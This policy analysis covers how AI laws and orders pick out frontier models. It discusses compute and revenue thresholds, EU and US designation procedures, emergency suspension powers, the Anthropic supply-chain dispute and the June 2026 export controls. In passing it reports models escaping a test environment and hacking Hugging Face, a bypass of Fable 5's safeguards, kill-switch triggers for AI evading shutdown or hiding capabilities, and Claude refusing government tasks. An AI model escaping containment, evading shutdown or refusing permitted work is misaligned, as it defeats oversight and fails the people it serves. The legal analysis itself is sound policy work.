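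Published accounts can only partly establish whether Microsoft is a very large frontier developer. Its latest yearly revenue, $331.8 billion, is 66 times the higher revenue threshold, which it could reach over three years. Microsoft also reported $32.5 billion of research and development spending in the year to June 2025, but did not list AI separately. If a third of that was for AI, Microsoft would pass the $10 billion threshold in one year. It would therefore almost certainly be a very large frontier developer if it has trained a model above 10^26 operations, but this cannot be determined from its accounts.

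State laws use a simpler test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, but later amendments replaced that test with California's revenue threshold.

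| Test | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU gatekeeper (presumption) | €7.5 billion EU turnover in each of three years, or €75 billion market value | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users, for three years |
| UK strategic market status | Turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK | Entrenched market power and strategic significance |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Above $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months | A model above 10^26 operations |
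| FRONTIER Act, very large | Above $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending over 36 months | A model above 10^26 operations |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large | Above $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | A model above 10^26 operations |

Some companies would be classified differently under the state and federal tests. A young developer with $200 million of revenue last year and $3 billion of AI spending over three years would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws. An established software company with $600 million of revenue and only $700 million of AI spending would count as large under the California and New York laws but not under the bill.

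This difference could become a legal problem. The bill as introduced would override state laws on catastrophic risk, and Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. But according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws, and may proceed without its Republican co-author. The state laws are less stringent than the bill for the young developer but more stringent for the software company. Trahan would have to specify in the new version whether to compare the laws as a whole or company by company.

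The sponsors have already changed one of the thresholds. Their June draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill dropped that condition from the lowest tier, so a non-profit laboratory that trained a large enough model would have at least the basic duties. In September, Rep. Jay Obernolte, the co-author, hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), but Trahan's changes make it hard to know which thresholds will remain.

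### What money misses

Revenue and spending are good criteria in several ways. Companies already record them for tax authorities and investors, auditors know how to check them, and it is hard to hide a billion dollars of payments to chip suppliers and cloud companies. A developer also can't lower its past spending by changing how it trains its next model.

The amount a developer spends is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. At the same rate, the smaller version of Kestrel, the imaginary flaw-finding model, which took 6 × 10^24 operations, would cost about $8 million, and the smallest ESM3 protein model would cost less than $10,000. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the final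 run. Even so, a spending threshold of $1 billion would miss Kestrel's developer unless the developer also spent heavily on other work.

The revenue condition creates another gap. A laboratory could raise $15 billion from investors, spend $12 billion of it on training and sell nothing. With no revenue, it would not qualify even as a large frontier developer under the bill. Such a laboratory may be one of the most important to inspect, because the public can't see what its models do. Removing the revenue condition, or accepting very high spending in place of revenue, would close the gap with little effect on small companies.

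A company that the compute threshold misses also falls outside the bill's tiers, even if it spends $20 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year avoids this gap because it does not depend on a particular model.

Counting affiliates' spending is sensible in principle, but it can produce awkward results. A small laboratory owned by an advertising group might spend $600 million on a frontier model while its sister companies spend $9.5 billion on AI that chooses which adverts to show. The bill counts AI spending of every kind, so the laboratory would be classed as very large. That may be the right result if the group would pay for the laboratory's next model, but it has little to do with the current one.

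The definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers companies that control each other, or are under common control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a developer directly. SB 53 uses the more usual wording, which covers both direct and indirect control. The bill does not define control, so it is unclear whether a cloud company with 30% of a developer's shares is an affiliate. It also does not specify whether a developer that leaves a group keeps the group's past spending in its 36-month total.

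A high threshold can also protect the companies already above it. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of licensed assessors could keep new competitors out. The bill requires only very large developers to use a licensed assessor, which weakens the argument because start-ups would not need one. The argument is stronger for a challenger about to pass $10 billion, if the established companies have already hired the few qualified assessors. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office to report on the market for assessors every year. These reports would reveal a shortage, but they would not relieve it.

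The official in charge could relieve some of the pressure by raising the money thresholds but, as with compute, the bill does not allow the official to lower them. An upward-only rule makes more sense for money than for compute, because inflation and rising training costs push more companies over a fixed amount. The rule would still be a mistake if better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model for much less money.

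### Power in a government's hands

None of these criteria works for a government. The two competition tests apply to businesses, and a defence ministry that trained its own model would have no sales and so no market share. It could spend $50 billion and still not meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". An illegal seizure of power would not be excluded, but a government that first gave itself emergency powers might argue that everything it did was lawful. Even an illegal coup might not meet the definition if it were bloodless, because the definition requires deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident.

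Governments can also have power over companies they do not own. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors to do so. An index of market shares would not have shown that influence, and a list of shareholders probably would not have either.

It would be more useful to look at who else has a comparable model and who can stop the government from misusing its own. An independent body could measure some of this. It could estimate how many months the best model outside the government lags behind the best one inside, count the officials who have to agree before anyone uses the model against people in the country, and check whether a court, a legislative committee or an auditor can inspect the logs. The estimate of the lag would be rough, and governments would want to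 keep all three findings secret.

The larger difficulty is that a government is unlikely to designate itself. The law could avoid this with an automatic trigger. If an agency has had sole access to a model for more than 90 days, and no organisation outside the government has anything as capable, the agency would have to notify a legislative committee and a court. The developer would have the same duty, so keeping the arrangement secret would require both to break the law. The trigger would work less well for a model the government trained itself, because protected disclosures by government staff might then be the only other source of information.

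## Making, challenging and reviewing the decision

Somebody has to apply the law's criterion to a particular model, and the developer will sometimes think the decision is wrong. The procedure determines who has to prove what and how long a mistake can last. Speed matters more here than in most regulation because a model may lead the field for only a few months, so a developer gains little from winning an appeal after a year.

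### The EU: the developer notifies

The European procedure normally starts when the developer notifies the European Commission. Article 52 of the AI Act requires this within two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the developer learns that it will. Since companies plan their computing power in advance, the deadline can pass before the model exists. A developer that commits on 1 March to a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training lasts until the summer.

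When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments poorly substantiated, it rejects them and the model keeps its status. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the developer's duties in the meantime.

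A company that notifies before training has to argue about characteristics that nobody can test yet. A developer training a model almost entirely on mathematical proofs might make its case from its training data alone, but the developer of an ordinary chatbot would have to forecast the chatbot's test results.

The Commission can also act without a notification from the provider. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a copy of the law's explanatory text, covers cases where nobody knew that the model met the requirements or where the provider failed to notify the Commission. The Commission may find such a model through its own monitoring or through a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, which has to give reasons for its suspicion. If the model is below the compute threshold, the Commission has to justify the designation itself.

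General EU law provides some protections that Article 52 leaves out. A company has the right to be heard before the Commission takes a decision against it and to receive written reasons for the decision. It then has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, which stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list lets a developer check whether a competitor's similar model is missing.

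Six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only for detailed reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. Read literally, this route is open only to providers whose models the Commission individually designated. The provider of a model that acquired the status through the compute presumption has no similar right, although the model becomes outdated just as fast. The Commission could presumably still take such a model off the list or raise the threshold, but the provider can't make it consider doing so.

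### The American order and its unpublished framework

The White House gave federal agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to set up the classified cyber test and the voluntary framework in section 3 of Executive Order 14409. The procedure has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model, possibly one still in training, is a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency.
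3. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to trusted partners.

A developer would have few ways to challenge the director's decision. The director does not have to give reasons, and the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order has no provision for appeal, expiry or removal, so a model could in principle stay covered even after free models can do the same things. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but not on the ground that officials had failed to follow the order.

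Section 3 also has the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing, but the Commerce Department still issued its June export order against two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a stark contradiction. Legally it probably isn't one, because the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. But the difference is small for a developer, because a request under a voluntary framework is hard to refuse if the government can stop a release under another law.

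The Center for American Progress thinks this has already happened. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration later gave what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch.

The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for information. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent, but the basic complaint is easy to verify.

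### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), has the most detailed procedure of the three. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a licensed outside assessor finds such a risk at a very large developer, it has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

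The order then goes through these stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too close for that. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it.
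3. **Final order.** This requires a written finding with its factual basis and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at that point.
4. **Rescission.** Every order has to state what would end it. The Secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the risk has gone, and must answer a developer's application within 14 days.

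If the developer waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 40, five days before the provisional order lapses. The Secretary cannot issue a final order after day 45. A developer could be restricted for 135 days before the first renewal, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

Congress would receive each order within three days and a report on the use of the power at least every six months. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. An order would also bind a buyer that succeeds the developer, and it would normally extend to fine-tuned versions and to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. Violators could be fined $10 million for each day of violation, and wilful violators could face up to 10 years in prison.

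Rep. Trahan's office presents the Secretary's burden of proof as one of the protections for developers. It protects them only at the hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. In court, the developer would bear the burden. A federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order only if it found the order arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

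The lack of court review for provisional orders is a bigger gap. No court could review one before a final order, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could therefore suspend its newest model for 45 days and let the order lapse, without a court ever reviewing whether the model posed a risk. This would be harder to do repeatedly, because the bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts and Congress would know about the first. But even one 45-day suspension could easily decide which company wins a large contract.

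It would be better to let the court review a provisional order after about two weeks. A judge might then lift a restriction during a real emergency, but would not have to, and could see secret evidence in private.

The evidence requirements also have a smaller gap. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods" for judging the risk. The Secretary could therefore avoid the assessment by never publishing any methods. Even a Secretary who wants to publish them might take a while, because the office that would advise the Secretary has many other duties, several due within 180 days of the law passing. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists these duties. A deadline for publishing the methods would help.

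### The AI Kill Switch Act, and where both bills stand

A competing House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Companies would have to build technical means to slow or stop their systems and report incidents within 15 days.

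The House "kill switch" bill has lower triggers than the FRONTIER Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists conduct that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage, attempts by an AI to hide its capabilities or evade shutdown, and loss of control. The last two are useful because they do not require anyone to predict a disaster, but they could be hard to apply, since researchers often disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability or just failing at a task.

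The AI kill switch bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident must occur outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties, but the breach began during a test with an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, also wanted to add rules on containing models.

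The Kill Switch Act applies to systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If the revenue must come from that particular model, a new model would be exempt for its first year, which is probably when an emergency order would matter most. Politico describes the test as revenue from "such technology", which would avoid this problem. At the rental price used earlier to estimate training costs, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. The larger version of Kestrel, the imaginary flaw-finding model, would cost about $83 million to train, so neither bill would cover it.

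The two powers would also conflict if Congress passed both bills as they stand. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only route unless another law expressly refers to section 8, so a developer could ask a court to block a Homeland Security shutdown order based on imminent catastrophic risk.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The US House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the new text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text therefore remains the only full version of the emergency procedure. The Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which the sponsors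 of both bills would have to reintroduce them.

Their chances may improve then. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers and that Lieu will be part of the House leadership. But the president can veto a law that limits presidential discretion, and in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

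### Should the criteria be secret?

Keeping a cyber benchmark secret has two benefits. If the tests use unpatched software flaws, publishing them would give attackers a list of targets, and even the choice of systems to test could reveal where the agency thinks defences are weak. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to deliberately keep its model just below the threshold.

The second benefit is smaller than it looks while the scheme is voluntary, because a developer can avoid the status by not taking part. The order also lets developers ask about models still in training, so a company that asks about many versions will learn roughly where the threshold is, but a newcomer with one model will not. Secrecy then mainly keeps information from outsiders and small competitors.

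Outsiders lose the ability to check whether officials treat similar models alike. Suppose one company's model solves 62% of the classified tasks and a competitor's solves 65%, and the director designates only the first. The director might have a good reason, such as the competitor's model having succeeded on less dangerous tasks, or a bad one. Nobody outside the government could tell which, and the first company might never learn that the second had scored higher.

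The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of what could go wrong. The administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back a developer while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The article offers no evidence that either has happened, but such evidence would be hard to find under a secret procedure. Just Security points out that the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being selected as trusted partners.

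In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout welcomed the executive order for rejecting mandatory licences but warned that a review based on classified benchmarks "can grow teeth later". A later administration could use it to pressure developers over lawful content or to slow defensive tools. Stout also doubts that models' ability to find flaws improves in sudden jumps. If each release adds only a little risk, case-by-case review may mostly create a bottleneck that rich, established companies can get through more easily.

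The NSA could open much of the process to scrutiny without telling an attacker much. School examiners keep the questions secret until the exam, but they publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the rules for appeals. The NSA could likewise keep its test tasks secret and publish the kinds of ability it tests, the steps of the decision, and how many models it has designated and refused each year. It could release old tasks once the software is repaired. Staff could score models without knowing who made them, although they might often guess. A judge or inspector with a security clearance could then compare the decisions and report publicly on whether they were consistent.

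### The supply-chain-risk dispute

The best evidence on whether a government might use a designation to punish a company comes from a case involving a different status, that of supply-chain risk. The Pentagon gave Anthropic that status under two laws in March 2026, and still excludes the company's Claude models from its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

The dispute began over a $200 million Pentagon contract held by Anthropic, which was the first frontier developer on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for anything lawful. On 27 February, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic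 from the federal supply chain. Four days later, Hegseth formally determined that there was a significant risk, an urgent need to act and no less intrusive measure reasonably available.

Two courts have since ruled differently on the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the broader law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse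 certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

The government's case has some substance. An army needs to know that its systems will work, and a buyer is normally free to reject a supplier's terms. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, according to the court, Claude had refused tasks requested by government users, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared a critical defence system might "fail to engage". On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term and not for its advocacy.

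Anthropic's supporters can reply that the Pentagon could have just ended the contract, but it went further and barred other companies from using Claude in defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade group CCIA, also criticised the ruling for making contractors' position less certain.

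The courts also disagreed about notice. Anthropic argues that Hegseth skipped the warning and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The D.C. majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon promptly told the company about the exclusion and let it contest the decision. An opportunity to respond is much less useful once a decision-maker has announced the outcome on social media, because reversing it would then be a public defeat.

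On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California injunction is permanent, but contractors still have to follow the other designation, made under FASCSA (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

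The evidence for retaliation is serious but contested. One court found retaliation, while another rejected a similar claim about a designation made in the same month and arising from the same dispute. Motives are hard to prove, and a good procedure would make them matter less. Here, the department that lost the argument over the contract also decided that the other party was a security risk. An official from another department, with no contract to negotiate, might have reached the same conclusion, and it would have been easier to believe.

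This is relevant to the executive order because the NSA is part of the Department of War, so the director who decides which models are covered answers to the Secretary who designated Anthropic. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision about a covered frontier model, though under the current rules there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

### A checklist for judging a procedure

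Some of these protections can exist on paper but do little in practice. Notice should come before the decision, and if an emergency prevents that, the official should have to justify the exception to someone else. Reasons should be specific enough for the developer to know what it would have to change. An appeal should go to someone outside the deciding department and finish while the model still has commercial value. An expiry date has little effect if an official can renew the status by signing the same document again.

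The safeguards on a decision should depend on how much harm it would do if it were wrong. A developer wrongly required to pay for extra tests loses some money, so the EU can reasonably put the burden of proof on the company and let the designation last. A suspension can make a developer lose customers and cut off people who rely on the model, so the government should have to prove its case quickly or lift the order.

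| Question | EU, Article 52 | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria public? | Yes, though the Annex XIII criteria have no weights | No | The legal definition is; methods for judging the risk are optional |
| Does the developer get notice and a hearing first? | Yes, under general EU law | Not required | Yes, unless the danger is too close |
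| Does it get written reasons? | Yes, under general EU law | Not required | Yes; only preliminary ones for a provisional order |
| Can it appeal to someone independent? | Yes, to the EU courts | Not under the order | Yes for final orders; only constitutional claims for provisional ones |
| Does the status or restriction expire? | No | No | After 45 or 90 days; unlimited renewals of final orders |
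| Can the developer get it removed? | It can ask every six months if the Commission designated the model | No procedure | Yes; the Secretary must answer within 14 days |

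## Restricting export and transfer of a model

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first time the US government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export law appealed to officials partly because it lets them act within hours. But Congress wrote the law to cover transfers, and most users of a hosted model never receive the model itself.

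### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs U.S. export controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations.

The regulations cover physical goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means only information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the drawings for a jet engine. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and each item's entry determines which countries an exporter needs a licence to send it to. Exporters can usually send unlisted items to most countries without a licence.

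Emailing a file abroad is an export, just like shipping a crate. If a laboratory in California shows controlled drawings to an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law also treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose.

BIS normally adds a control by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Keeping the control private avoids warning those customers to stock up, but this is much less useful for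 a consumer product, because its users will notice at once that it has gone.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first added model weights to its export control list in January 2025, in the final days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was mainly about chips, created entry 4E091 for what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending them abroad would have required a licence, except for companies based in the United States and some close allies.

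The rule also tried to close two ways around the control. It claimed jurisdiction over some weights that developers produced abroad with American technology. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it also told American cloud companies to be wary when a foreign company's US subsidiary trained an advanced model on their servers and then wanted the weights. Otherwise a foreign developer could have trained a model in the United States and downloaded it abroad.

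Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption would automatically narrow the control as open models improved. This makes sense, because keeping a model from foreigners achieves little if they can download a better one.

Because of the first exemption, a developer would have needed a licence to sell one copy of its weights to a bank in India, but not to post the same file online for everyone. Few companies would give away a product worth billions of dollars to avoid applying for a licence, so this probably wasn't much of a loophole in practice. But the rule did not restrict open release, the one kind of transfer that nobody can reverse, so a government worried about dangerous capability would need some other power to deal with it.

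The weights control never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to the firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Many accounts describe the rule as rescinded in 2025 because of the earlier announcement.

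No entry on the American export control list now specifically covers the weights of an advanced model. A developer could probably sell them to a buyer in most countries without a licence, unless the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter requiring one. This is odd because in June the government used the same body of law to stop foreigners from even typing questions into a model.

### The order of 12 June

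Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a few organisations doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

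David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that before issuing the order, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or foreign transfer of either model, including deemed exports. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report, carried by News Times (2026), adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. It did cite two legal powers:

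- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The order was much broader, covering even a nurse in Canada and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

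Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also barred some people inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston. Anthropic would have had to check citizenship or residence papers, and it had no reliable way to do so in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone. With more notice it could have built the checks, but every American would then have had to prove their status to use the models.

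The newsletter Transformer argued in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that officials intended to take Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and used a foreign-access rule because no law let them do so directly. This is plausible, since one official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. If it is true, the legal grounds in the letter were not the officials' real reasons.

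### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. They included the co-author of the FRONTIER Act and a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains their 12 questions. The members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies, what facts supported the finding about military intelligence, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what would lead Commerce to lift the order.

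On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained fully restricted.

So the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That order is reasonable if the concern was public access, because Anthropic knew who was using Mythos 5 and could monitor them. It fits less well with the claim that foreign nationality was the problem, because foreign employees of the approved organisations could now use the more dangerous version.

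Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Spencer Fane, the third letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

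Anthropic's account of the deal is more detailed. The company trained a new safety filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It promised government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments were formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while the government was keeping its main product off the market. A company in that position would probably agree to many terms it would otherwise refuse.

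Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later made this pressure fairly explicit. According to S&P Global, a congressman asked him in July how the government could get the next developer to join the voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, and Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### How dangerous was the flaw?

Most of the argument about whether the order was justified concerned how much capability the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards exposed. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that if every developer had to recall a widely used product over such a finding, nearly all new releases would stop. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order did not prevent anyone in China from using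 AI to find those vulnerabilities.

Security experts mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane, while the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted more than 100 signatories. Many of the signatories presumably use such models for defence and wanted this one back, but they are also best placed to judge whether the demonstrated ability was ordinary.

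Sacks, by contrast, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior official's statement to Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem had led to the controls. The administration could have made a better argument than either of these. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The Amazon researchers showed the minimum that could be got out of Fable 5, and a more determined attacker might have got much more. Officials who could not rule this out on a Friday afternoon had some reason to want a pause.

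That argument supports a pause of a few days to test how much the technique could do. It weakens with each week without new evidence, and the government published none. Anthropic also says that Commerce's testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that CAISI assesses such risks for the department. If CAISI thought that well of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what purpose the last two weeks of the restriction served.

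Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed a way to settle such disputes faster. They would score each technique for bypassing safeguards on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. In June, Anthropic argued mainly about the first, while the best case for the order depended on the second. With a shared scale, both sides would at least have argued about the same thing, but developers should not be the only ones who score flaws in their own products.

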